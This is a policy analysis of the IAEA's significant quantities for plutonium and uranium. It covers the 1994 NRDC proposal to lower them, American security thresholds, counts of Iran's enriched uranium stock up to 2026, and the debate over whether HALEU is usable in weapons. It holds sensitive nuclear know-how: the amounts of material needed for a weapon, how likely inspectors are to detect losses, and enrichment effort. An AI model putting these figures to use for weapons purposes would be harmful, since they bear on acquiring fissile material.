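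The same arithmetic slightly weakens the NRDC's case. With the same instruments and visits, inspectors would have an 8 percent chance of noticing the loss of 1 kg of plutonium, whatever the significant quantity was. A lower significant quantity does, however, change what the agency has to report as a failure, which puts pressure on governments to pay for better safeguards.

Pellaud said the agency was studying changes to its quantities and other parameters as part of a larger reform, and promised that it would put proposals to its Board of Governors in March 1995. The reform was Programme 93+2, so called because it began in 1993 and was due to take two years. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) describes the results. The agency had recently learned of Iraq's secret weapon programme and was struggling to verify North Korea's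 declared stock, and its proposals concentrated on getting more information from states and more access to sites. Blix presented them to the Board in March, and the Board endorsed their general direction, but the significant quantities did not change.

That order of priorities was defensible, because Iraq had built much of its programme at places that inspectors never visited, where the size of a significant quantity made no difference. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, likewise judged in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that finding undeclared facilities was probably more important than making small improvements at declared ones. But it warned that states would find diversion more attractive if safeguards at declared sites deteriorated until diversion became easy.

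Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able to Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, later reached a similar conclusion from the four best-known cases of illicit nuclear activity. The agency appeared to be meeting its formal goals for timely detection while the activity went on, yet it caught only North Korea. Cochran and Paine's reform would have tightened goals of this kind, but it is difficult to see how that would have exposed the other three cases.

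### Designers, industry and the question of who the adversary is

Several people who had worked on weapons commented on the proposal in the same week. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government on nuclear arms, favoured lowering the plutonium figure "at least to four kilograms and perhaps somewhat less", on the condition that the number represent the amount that is hazardous. William Quirk, a weapons expert at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, thought the exact figure mattered less than having the discussion in public, and would lower it if economically feasible. Ted Taylor, who had designed bombs at Los Alamos, said the NRDC had performed a public service.

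Garwin and Quirk were answering different questions. Garwin's 4 kg is a judgment about weapons, which he would presumably hold to whatever inspections cost, while Quirk's answer could change with the IAEA's budget. Much of the argument since 1994 has gone wrong over this difference, because one number has to serve as both an estimate of the hazard and a work target for inspectors, and a value that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

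Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos for two decades, disagreed vehemently. He did not dispute what skilled designers could do, but he doubted that terrorists could do it and thought that announcing a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake". His objection does not support keeping the IAEA's 8 kg, because the agency's inspectors monitor governments, some of which employ very good engineers.

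Mark was right, however, that a kilogram of plutonium poses a different problem in the hands of a smuggler's customer than in the hands of a state with a weapons laboratory. The NRDC timed its campaign to the smuggling cases, and its letter to Blix described the significant quantities as a standard for preventing "diversion or theft". Combining the two problems made its proposal sound more urgent but also made it easier to attack.

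The plutonium industry objected to lowering the quantities. Marilyn Meigs, of the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, a company that separated plutonium from spent fuel, said that the "hidden agenda" was to shut down reprocessing. She said that plants would have to refit everything to measure smaller quantities, at a cost nobody would bear. She added that no diversion had ever taken place from a safeguarded site, and that diplomats would do better to bring renegade states under the existing rules.

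Meigs was at least partly right about Cochran's motive, and Cochran was fairly open about it. Cochran told the *New York Times* that the world would be better off without weapon-usable materials in commerce, and that as long as they were there, safeguards should be good enough to protect them. But his motive has no bearing on how much plutonium a weapon needs. The claim that no diversion had occurred is more relevant, but if inspectors could easily miss the loss of several kilograms at a plant, their failure to detect a diversion is only modest evidence that there was none.

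The *New York Times* also reported that unnamed weapons experts thought the figures were probably high because of disinformation. In their view, governments wanted would-be nuclear states and terrorists to believe that bombs were hard to build, and wanted controls loose enough for the nuclear industry to grow. Papers that have come out since then do not support this explanation. They show that Swedish researchers estimated the figures for a study of costs and that American officials adopted the same figures in a hurry, without analysis. Secrecy did limit what anyone could say publicly to correct the figures, which may be enough to explain the experts' suspicion.

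None of these people argued that a capable state would need 8 kg. Kyd conceded that it would not, Pellaud avoided the question, Mark discussed a different adversary, and Meigs discussed expense. Their replies suggest that the IAEA's figure had few defenders as a statement of how much material a weapon requires. They do not prove the NRDC's figure of 1 kg, which was the lowest anyone proposed and which some experts told the *New York Times* was too restrictive.

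### The American figures

The US Energy Department, which makes the country's nuclear weapons, had recently declared that 4 kg of plutonium is enough for one. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this all but confirmed many analysts' view that the IAEA's thresholds were probably higher than the amounts a nation would need even for its first explosive. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, responded to the NRDC by asking her experts to review how much material needed safeguarding.

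The 4 kg figure came from a decision about what officials were allowed to say. Saying that 4 kg is sufficient does not rule out that less would be enough, and Garwin's "perhaps somewhat less" suggests that he did not consider it a minimum.

The department later used the same number as its own significant quantity. SRS Watch's *DOE* (2021), a notice from a group that monitors the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, quotes a March 2021 Los Alamos report that attributes the difference between the two agencies' figures to different assumptions about the adversary. The quoted passage does not describe either adversary, so readers cannot tell which kind of actor the 4 kg plutonium figure assumes.

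American security rules used lower figures still. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil plants, applied its strictest requirements for guarding and accounting to anyone who held a "formula quantity". The formula, in kilograms, was:

formula total = uranium-235 in HEU + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

The strictest rules applied once the weighted total reached 5 kg, so either 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 was enough. A site with 1 kg of plutonium, counted as 2.5 kg, and 3 kg of uranium-235 had a total of 5.5 kg and passed the limit, although neither amount would have reached it alone.

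The Energy Department's rules for its own sites distinguished between forms of material. The next table gives the main figures as of 1995, the later 4 kg figure, and the NRDC's proposal.

| Figure | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in HEU | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg | Size of loss that inspectors try to detect |
| Energy Department, strictest security, other high-grade forms | 6 kg | 20 kg | Guarding and accounting at the department's sites |
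| Energy Department significant quantity | 4 kg | – | Assessing how attractive material is to an adversary |
| Energy Department, strictest security, pure metal and similar products | 2 kg | 5 kg | Guarding and accounting at the department's sites |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, formula quantity | 2 kg | 5 kg | Guarding and accounting at licensed civil sites |
| NRDC proposal | 1 kg | 3 kg | Replacing the IAEA's significant quantity |

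Security rules are mainly about thieves and terrorists, who would usually be less capable than a government, yet the thresholds in those rules are a quarter or a fifth of the IAEA's. If the thresholds depended only on skill, the security thresholds would be higher than the IAEA's, so the table does not rank adversaries from least to most skilled.

The rules' purposes explain more of the difference between them. A security threshold applies to what a site holds. A thief might take all of it at once or combine it with material from elsewhere, so a cautious regulator makes the rule stricter by setting the threshold well below the amount needed for one weapon. The IAEA's significant quantity includes an allowance for losses, which raises the figure and makes the rule less strict. A low security threshold requires a limited number of sites to hire more guards, whereas a low significant quantity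 requires inspectors to find smaller discrepancies, which plants may be unable to measure.

The American rules are therefore weaker evidence against the IAEA than they first appear. The commission never claimed that a weapon takes 2 kg, just as the IAEA does not claim that one takes 8 kg. The department's 4 kg figure is more damaging to the IAEA because it is a statement about weapons.

The department's two rows for strict security also suggest a refinement that the IAEA's quantities lack. The department's limit for plutonium was 2 kg, or 6 kg if the material needed more work before anyone could use it. The IAEA keeps its quantity at 8 kg for metal, powder and spent fuel alike, and allows for the extra work through its deadlines for detection.

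### Later reviews

By 2012 the NRDC's view of the numbers had become fairly common among specialists, but some still saw a use for the old figures. Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012), in *Significant Quantities Rant*, wrote that Cochran and Paine had "long and convincingly argued" for a lower value, at least in some contexts, and noted that China could build a weapon with far less HEU than terrorists would need. They still thought the significant quantity was useful, because governments had agreed on it and it gave a reference point that did not depend on anyone's design skill. They added that an official could quote it more easily than get an estimate from the intelligence analysts at Livermore.

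They mainly criticized careless conversion of uranium mass into numbers of bombs. The White House had announced the removal of more than 400 kg of HEU from over ten countries, "enough for 16 nuclear bombs". That figure evidently came from dividing 400 by 25. But the 25 kg refers to uranium-235, and some of this uranium was enriched to only about 36 percent. If that was the average, the 400 kg contained 144 kg of uranium-235, or a little under six significant quantities. In effective kilograms, the IAEA's other unit, the same stock comes to about 52, which Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues equated with two significant quantities.

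The episode supports part of their defence. An agreed figure lets other people check a claim, and here it let them find an error of nearly a factor of three. A precise, secret estimate would not have helped them. But this only justifies having a common unit, and one of 4 kg would serve just as well once everyone was used to it.

Moore refers readers to a 2016 article in the *Nonproliferation Review* in which Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko asked whether the quantities were consistent with one another. They compared the IAEA's values with the categories that national regulators use, and found that the agency might be regulating some materials too lightly while keeping disproportionately tight accounts of others. Staff at the American regulator had complained in 1978 that accounting for low-enriched uranium was disproportionately tight. The article's proposals were meant to both improve safeguards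 and reduce costs, though the authors acknowledged drawbacks.

Kyd and Cochran both assumed that revision meant lower numbers and more work. But if some quantities are too strict, the IAEA could relax those and spend the inspectors' time on the others. It is uncertain how much time this would save. Plutonium and HEU already take far more inspection per significant quantity than natural uranium does, so relaxing the entries for less sensitive material may not free many days.

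Lisowski (2021) revived the original criticism in *Grim Prospect*, a report prepared for the US State Department by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. Cochran and Paine had based their case mainly on the designer's skill. Lisowski instead modelled the casualties from a small nuclear weapon in five large Middle Eastern cities and concluded that it could harm as many people as the bombs of 1945 did. On that view, a state doesn't need a bomb as large as those, and inspectors should care about the material for a smaller one. The report questioned the credibility of the IAEA's quantities and called for substantially more frequent inspections.

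Lisowski drew attention to a mismatch between the IAEA's definition and its numbers. The definition already covers small weapons in principle, but the figures of 8 kg and 25 kg came from an estimate for a warhead about as powerful as the 1945 bombs.

### What a lower number would cost

In December 2025, Moore returned to the cost of lowering the quantities. He wrote that if the IAEA halved the plutonium figure to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. This would have a huge effect on the budget of a chronically underfunded agency, so any change in the quantities becomes "a politically charged issue among the member states".

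The doubling is a reasonable guess at the total workload, but it does not follow from the rules. Under them, the interval between visits is based on the conversion time, which depends much more on a material's form than on its amount. A store with 400 kg of plutonium would therefore be due the same number of visits under either figure. The extra visits would be at small sites. The Office of Technology Assessment expected more frequent inspections at several small facilities in states that had less than one significant quantity under the existing definition but would have at least one under a stricter definition.

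At large stores, the cost would come from longer visits. In a store of 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, inspectors would have to measure 87 containers for a 90 percent chance of picking an affected one if 8 kg were missing, and 137 if 4 kg were missing. For the NRDC's 1 kg they would have to measure 180, because the loss could be in a single container, and their instruments would also have to detect that only half of its plutonium was gone. Cutting the quantity from 8 kg to 4 kg adds almost 60 percent to the measurements, and cutting it to 1 kg slightly more than doubles them. Kyd's rough 1994 estimate looks fair for a store like this.

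No such calculation is possible for plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid. Accounting at the largest of them cannot reliably detect a loss of 8 kg, and more visits would not make a loss of 1 kg detectable. If the significant quantity were lowered, the IAEA would have to rely even more on cameras and seals, require operators to stop and clean out their plants far more often, or admit that it could not safeguard some plants to its own standard. Meigs feared the more frequent shutdowns, while Cochran, who wanted plutonium out of commerce, would probably have been content with the admission.

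Governments had shown little willingness to pay for even the existing standard. They had held the safeguards budget to roughly zero real growth since 1985, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and when they approved a modest increase for 1992, the money never arrived because the collapsing Soviet Union didn't pay its contribution. Many members also see safeguards as half of a bargain in which the agency also helps them with civil nuclear technology. They resist an increase for inspectors without a matching one for technical assistance, so lowering the threshold could cost much more than the inspections alone.

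Roberts found that the number of significant quantities under safeguards increased fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the number of days inspectors worked stayed roughly constant. Better methods explain part of the difference. *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), attributes significant savings to computers and improved equipment. The IAEA could perhaps also handle some of the extra work of a stricter standard, unless it has already used those savings to keep up with the increase in material.

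A limited budget is a good reason not to promise inspections that nobody will fund, but not to leave 8 kg in a definition about what "cannot be excluded". The IAEA could publish a lower figure for the amount a capable state might use and openly keep 8 kg as the loss its inspectors are equipped to look for. This would add almost nothing to the cost of inspections. It would also put the gap that Moore calls an arguable "hole" in the system into the agency's own glossary, and member states would then have to explain why they were not paying to close it.

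## 2010 to 2026: Iran's enrichment and the counting of potential weapons

Mostly specialists have debated the size of a significant quantity (SQ), but many more people have encountered the IAEA's measures in news about Iran. Since 2010, governments and journalists have used the 20 percent line to judge how far Iran has enriched its uranium, and the SQ to estimate how many weapons that uranium might yield.

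Until February 2010, Iran had enriched uranium only to about the level of power-reactor fuel. It then began enriching some to about 20 percent, saying that it needed fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, a 5-megawatt reactor used for research, training and irradiating materials. The explanation was at least technically sound, because the reactor runs on 20 percent fuel. It originally used HEU that the United States supplied in the 1960s, and later switched to fuel just under 20 percent, the level that the international fuel-cycle study of 1980 had recommended. That recommendation was meant to keep weapon-usable uranium out of civil trade, but it also gave any country with its own enrichment plant a civil reason to enrich to 20 percent.

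### The limits of 2015

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The negotiators set their own limits instead of using the 20 percent line or the SQ. Iran agreed not to enrich above 3.67 percent and to hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium for fifteen years. TRT World contrasts the 3.67 percent limit with Iran's later enrichment to 60 percent. The 300 kg was the weight of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67 percent enrichment, that uranium includes about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, or a tenth of one SQ of LEU.

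The deal had the same two parts as Lawrence Hafstad's export rule of 1954, a ceiling on enrichment and a national cap on quantity. Hafstad thought uranium up to 10 percent needed no cap, and his customers had no plants that could enrich it further. Iran had such plants, so the negotiators capped even ordinary reactor-grade uranium. American officials said the limits, together with restrictions on Iran's centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), would keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one weapon. The cap was also easier to enforce than Hafstad's because inspectors in Iran could add up the whole stock. Their tasks included counting the low-enriched uranium still being processed inside the plants (IAEA 2025).

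President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. Exactly a year later Iran began to drop its commitments under the deal step by step, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped observing them altogether, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran had resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent that January, and it began enriching to 60 percent in April. In March 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent had grown from 182 kg to 275 kg in one quarter, as quoted in Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025).

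In a statement that the IAEA circulated in 2025, Iran objected, correctly, that enrichment to 60 percent "is not prohibited under the NPT" (the Non-Proliferation Treaty). Levite and Dalton (2026) write in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that enrichment above 20 percent has few legitimate peaceful uses but that no treaty forbids it. The 20 percent line affects how the IAEA inspects uranium, not whether a state may make it. However, UN Security Council resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment. The IAEA's board treats these resolutions as back in force since September 2025, and Iran rejects them. Unlike the treaty and the resolutions, the 2015 deal, which has lapsed, allowed Iran to enrich uranium up to a set limit.

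### Separative work

*Uranium Enrichment* (2021), a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, states that enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, which is 90 percent enrichment. Engineers measure this effort in separative work, which they calculate from the amount of uranium that enters a plant, the amounts that leave as product and as waste, and the enrichment of each.

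Enrichment removes uranium-238, and most of it has to be removed early on. Of a thousand atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant keeps all 7, it has to remove about 965 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 20 percent, but only about 27 more to reach 90 percent. Separative work is not a simple count of atoms, so the share of the work needed to reach 20 percent differs somewhat from the share of atoms removed.

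The fact sheet gives this as the "simple answer" to why the 20 percent line matters, but Hafstad asked whether a country could make a weapon from the fuel as delivered. The effort already spent on enriching a batch of uranium matters little if a government has a research reactor and no way to enrich, but if it has working enrichment plants, the remaining enrichment would take little time. The line was originally used to judge whether uranium was usable in a weapon as it was, and is now also used to judge how long a state would need to enrich it further. There is no reason why both judgments should lead to the same percentage.

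The effort needed for enrichment is not a reason to draw the line at 20 percent in particular either. In the same example, a plant has to remove about 825 atoms to reach 4 percent, so ordinary power-reactor fuel has already lost most of its uranium-238. The remaining effort falls smoothly as enrichment rises, and a government concerned mainly with time could defend a line at 5 or 10 percent just as well. The negotiators of 2015, who were concerned with time, chose a much lower enrichment ceiling and also capped the stockpile. The IAEA accounts for time only coarsely, setting the same standard one-year detection deadline for LEU at 19 percent as for LEU at 4 percent.

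### Enough for ten bombs

One SQ of HEU is 25 kg of uranium-235. At 60 percent enrichment, that takes 25 ÷ 0.6, or about 42 kg, of uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock at 60 percent at 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the rest is an estimate. The full amount comes to 10.6 SQs and the verified part to 10.4. Dividing the full amount by 25 instead of 42, as the White House once did with HEU removed from other countries, would give almost 18.

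The next table applies the same method to all of Iran's enriched uranium in the form of hexafluoride. The IAEA gives only the upper limit of enrichment for each batch, so the figures in the last two columns are maximums.

| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235 | SQs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 0.5 or 1.5 |
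| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |

The third row has two values because uranium at exactly 20 percent is HEU and uranium just below that is LEU. The 60 percent material makes up less than 5 percent of the total weight but about two-thirds of the SQs.

Grossi said that the stock could allow Iran to build as many as 10 bombs if it decided to, but that this did not mean it had one, according to the Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). A common version, which Shafaq News took from a Reuters report, is that the uranium would be enough for about 10 weapons "if further enriched". The IAEA's table has no such condition and classes all HEU as direct-use material. The condition makes little difference to the count, because an SQ is a weight of uranium-235, and further enrichment concentrates the uranium-235 without adding any.

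Strictly, the result means that Iran had about ten times the amount of material at which the IAEA cannot rule out the making of one nuclear explosive. The count depends on the disputed figure of 25 kg per SQ. With the 3 kg that Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine proposed in 1994, the same stock would be 88 SQs. Neither count is a forecast of Iran's arsenal, because the calculation leaves out whether Iran could build a working weapon, how long that would take and whether its leaders wanted one.

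Counting weapons this way also reverses the purpose of the SQ, which the IAEA uses to decide how large a loss its inspectors should detect. Before the strikes, inspectors had verified 98 percent of the 60 percent stock, and Iran's 2025 statement called it "fully under the Agency's monitoring and verification". The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, but over undeclared material and activities elsewhere. The 60 percent uranium alarmed governments because of how much Iran had openly declared. The public count of potential weapons rose from about four to more than ten in less than a year, even though inspectors could verify almost all of that stock.

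Levite and Dalton warn that a state that wants others to know how close it is to a weapon can let the IAEA document its progress, and that the agency's reports may lend credibility to the state's claim that it followed the rules.

### The nuclear threshold

Levite and Dalton define a threshold state as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They distinguish it from a latent state, which has gained useful abilities through civil or other military work without planning a weapon, and from a state at a less advanced stage of hedging, which deliberately keeps the option open but is further from a weapon. Besides nuclear material, a threshold state needs the ability to build a warhead, a means of delivery, armed forces that can handle the weapon, and a policy for holding back while using its position for political ends.

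The IAEA's routine mandate covers only nuclear material. Analysts mostly focus on material too, and estimate "breakout time", usually the time a state would need to produce one SQ of weapon-usable material. Levite and Dalton find this understandable, because material is the main bottleneck and is easier to observe and count than the other parts of a weapons program, but they call the result "at best a partial and imprecise indication". They also describe the IAEA's 8 kg and 25 kg as conservative estimates for a first weapon. If "conservative" means cautious, that description is doubtful, because a cautious warning threshold would be low and most critics of the SQ think it is too high.

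Breakout time also stops being informative once a state has the material. By the IAEA's classification, a country with ten SQs of HEU needs no time to produce its first SQ. Levite and Dalton note that once Iran reached the threshold, American assessments of the danger under President Joe Biden came to depend mainly on the intentions of Iran's leaders.

Examples from other countries suggest that a count of SQs is, by itself, weak evidence of whether a country is preparing to build weapons. Japan's domestic stock of civil plutonium equals about a hundred times as many SQs as Iran's 60 percent uranium. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, but they find little public evidence that it has active plans to do so. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site. South Africa had not yet produced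 any HEU, so a count of SQs would have given no warning.

Levite and Dalton would add context to the count by asking whether an activity fits its stated civil purpose, whether separate activities fit together as parts of a weapons effort, and whether the programme has the usual features of a civil one, such as normal safety and liability arrangements. They see no plausible civil use for a stock of 60 percent enriched uranium as large as Iran's, which counts against Iran on the first question. But they expect well-informed assessors acting in good faith to disagree on these judgments. An SQ count is cruder, but Iran and its opponents could agree on the arithmetic as long as inspectors had access to the uranium.

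### The stock since June 2025

Inspectors lost that access on 13 June 2025. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi the same day that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials", and Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. In September the two men agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on the uranium's location and quantity.

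By February 2026 inspectors had visited twelve of the thirteen declared facilities that the strikes had spared, but none of those that were hit. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. That month the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance, and asked to check what was inside. Iran replied that the complex had been attacked and that normal safeguards were untenable. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a second war, with further strikes on nuclear sites.

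Diplomacy has not restored the IAEA's access. After a preliminary agreement between the United States and Iran, Grossi noted that Iran had declared it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons, but said that "intentions are not enough", according to Naharnet's *'Very strong' nuclear verification needed in Iran, IAEA head says* (2026). At the UN Security Council in October, he asked for immediate access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports.

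In another report to its members on 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the first strikes (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says talks on inspections cannot go ahead while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities, but it promises to resume full safeguards when conditions permit (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). At a board meeting six days after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

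The 440.9 kg is therefore an estimate for a single day in 2025. The strikes may have destroyed or buried some of the uranium, and Iran may have moved it or enriched more. The IAEA says it cannot provide any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts. Iran may now have more or less than 10.6 SQs, yet five months after the first strikes the Associated Press was still writing that Iran "maintains" the 440.9 kg.

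The SQ is still useful for judging how much uncertainty is acceptable. Even if the strikes had made 90 percent of the June 2025 stock of 60 percent enriched uranium unrecoverable, the remaining 44 kg would slightly exceed one SQ. A report that most of the uranium was destroyed would therefore not show that less than one SQ remained.

The SQ also determines how accurately inspectors would have to measure the stock if they returned. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of 42 kg, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, they would need a standard error of at most about 13 kg, or 3 percent of the stock. That should be easy if the containers are intact, but it may be impossible if bombing damaged many of them.

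By early December 2026 the IAEA had been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium for almost eighteen months, against a goal of one month. The IAEA notes that the longer this lasts, the greater the risk that it cannot give assurance that the material remains in peaceful use. In January 2026 it warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no material had been diverted. This is weaker than a finding that Iran has diverted uranium. To make that finding, inspectors would probably need to see the places where the uranium was stored.

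## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over uranium just below 20 percent

Most new power reactor designs would run on high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is more enriched than ordinary reactor fuel but below 20 percent. The industry counts uranium enriched to 5 percent or more as HALEU, while the dispute about weapons concerns the range from 10 to just under 20 percent. The IAEA classes all of it as indirect-use material. Since 2024, American specialists have disagreed about whether that classification is still safe, because reactor companies now want HALEU by the tonne.

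HALEU allows a reactor to produce more power and run longer on its fuel. Some of the smallest designs lose so many neutrons that they could not start on ordinary fuel. Most designers favour 19.75 percent because more uranium-235 nearly always makes their work easier and governments discourage the use of HEU. TerraPower's planned 345-megawatt Natrium reactor would use fuel averaging 18.5 percent, according to Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*. Oklo, another American company, plans to use 19.75 percent in its 50-megawatt Aurora.

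The new projects need from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of HALEU, according to *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025). The next table shows why the amount matters. It counts three hypothetical stocks of fresh fuel in significant quantities (SQs), first under the IAEA's present rules and then as if the agency treated HALEU like HEU.

| Fresh fuel | Uranium-235 | SQs now | SQs if classed with HEU |
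|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactor, 25 kg at 19.75 percent | 4.9 kg | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| Very small power reactor, 300 kg at 19.75 percent | 59 kg | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Larger power reactor, 5 tonnes at 18.5 percent | 925 kg | 12 | 37 |

The research reactor's fuel is far below one significant quantity (SQ) under either classification, so the choice between them hardly mattered while research reactors were the main users. The very small power reactor has less than one SQ under the present rules and more than two under the other classification.

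Supply is still far behind what the industry has asked for. In 2018 the industry's lobbying organisation, the Nuclear Energy Institute, urged the US government to make more than a hundred tons of HALEU available each year by the late 2020s. The American Nuclear Society's *Savannah River Site could produce 3.1 MT of HALEU* reports a 2025 government plan to obtain 3.1 tonnes by diluting more highly enriched uranium. If all of it were at 19.75 percent, it would contain about 612 kg of uranium-235, or 8 SQs. The same amount of uranium-235 in HEU would be 24 SQs, so diluting HEU to just below 20 percent reduces the number of SQs by two-thirds without removing any uranium-235.

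In 2025 the Energy Department chose eight companies to receive HALEU from government stocks (American Nuclear Society, *DOE allocates HALEU to Antares, Standard Nuclear, and ACU/Natura*, 2025). The department has also awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build new production capacity. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had not documented any analysis of whether its actions would be enough to start commercial production.

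### The article in *Science*

In June 2024 the journal *Science* published *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, by Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Frank von Hippel and Richard Garwin. They concluded that a government or a terrorist group could make a practical weapon directly from uranium enriched above about 12 percent. Kemp is a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Garwin, a physicist, had favoured lowering the IAEA's plutonium figure in 1994.

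Their main evidence is a calculation that applies published data to a simple formula from the wartime bomb programme. Some of the formula's constants come from classified weapon tests, so they substituted rough approximations from unclassified systems. The figure of "about 12 percent" is therefore an informed estimate from open sources, not a measured boundary.

They also cite people who had access to the secret data. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 report treated uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent as significant for weapons if a country had enough of it. In 1984 Carson Mark, the former head of weapon design at Los Alamos, told Congress that HALEU was usable in weapons down to 10 percent enrichment. His testimony is useful here because he was not an alarmist; ten years later he opposed lowering the significant quantities.

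American national laboratories have put the matter less strongly. Lyman's 2025 paper summarises their public reports as saying that using HALEU directly in weapons is impractical but not impossible. The two sides may therefore disagree less about physics than about what counts as "practical", a word Los Alamos also used in 1954. A design that an air force would reject as too heavy and unreliable might still satisfy a government that wanted one weapon quickly.

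Later rules ignored quantity, which is odd if officials knew in 1954 that it mattered. Kemp and colleagues trace the omission to a mid-1960s study by the Atomic Energy Commission, which led to domestic security rules that exempted any amount of uranium below 20 percent. The reasons remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues offer two likely ones. First, a single research reactor held too little HALEU for a weapon, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several reactors at once. Second, an industry panel advising the commission expected plutonium to become the normal reactor fuel, and HALEU would have added little to the danger in a world full of separated plutonium. Uranium turned out to be plentiful and cheap, and plutonium never became the normal fuel.

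The article asked Congress to have weapons-laboratory experts review the risk, with an independent body checking their work and publishing an unclassified summary. It called for the outside check because the Energy Department, the natural sponsor of the review, was also a major funder of HALEU reactors. It also recommended keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent enrichment and, if companies continued to use richer fuel, requiring sites with enough of it to pose a risk to guard it as strictly as HEU and plutonium.

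### The American Nuclear Society's objections

That September, the American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, published an open letter to the editor of *Science*. The society agreed that the risks of HALEU deserved careful consideration but rejected most of the article. Its authors replied in the society's magazine, *Nuclear News*, in November 2024. Three of them replied again in *Science* on 31 January 2025, in a letter that Maize quotes.

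The society objected most strongly to the idea of the United States changing the threshold alone. It wrote that governments had agreed on the present definitions through the IAEA, and that a separate American rule would weaken the country's work with its allies. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel answered that treaties leave nuclear security to each state. They added that the United States had often done the early studies behind international standards, and gave the original American limit on HALEU exports as an example.

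Their answer is right about the rules for guards and fences, which each government sets for itself. It is weaker on the IAEA's classification of uranium, because a purely American definition would not change what inspectors do in other countries. The society also overstates the care and international deliberation behind the 20 percent line, which American officials first chose partly to suit reactor designers.

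The society also wrote that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than sixty years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert or misuse it. The three authors replied that this record comes from a period when HALEU was used only in small quantities. That reply seems decisive, since few of those reactors would have held enough to be worth stealing. IAEA safeguards would not settle the matter either if Kemp and colleagues are right that HALEU can be used in a weapon without further enrichment, because the agency's one-year deadline for detecting its loss would then be much too long.

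The society had a better point about engineering when it wrote that assembling an explosive from HALEU would be very complex, and impossible with certain types of fuel. The article treats HALEU mostly as one material, but companies plan to use it in several forms, some of which may be much more useful to a thief than others. The society was less fair in claiming that the article calls uranium weapon-usable merely because it has a critical mass. The article sets its limit well above the enrichment at which a chain reaction becomes possible, on the grounds that anything lower would be impractical.

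It also criticised them for asking for a study while announcing the result. The criticism has some basis, since the article says that a "key outcome" of the review should be a lower limit, before anyone has done the research. The society asked why people with security clearances would discuss the subject in public if the claim were true. That complaint is hard to reconcile with its description of the calculation as "largely meaningless", because a meaningless calculation would not reveal secrets.

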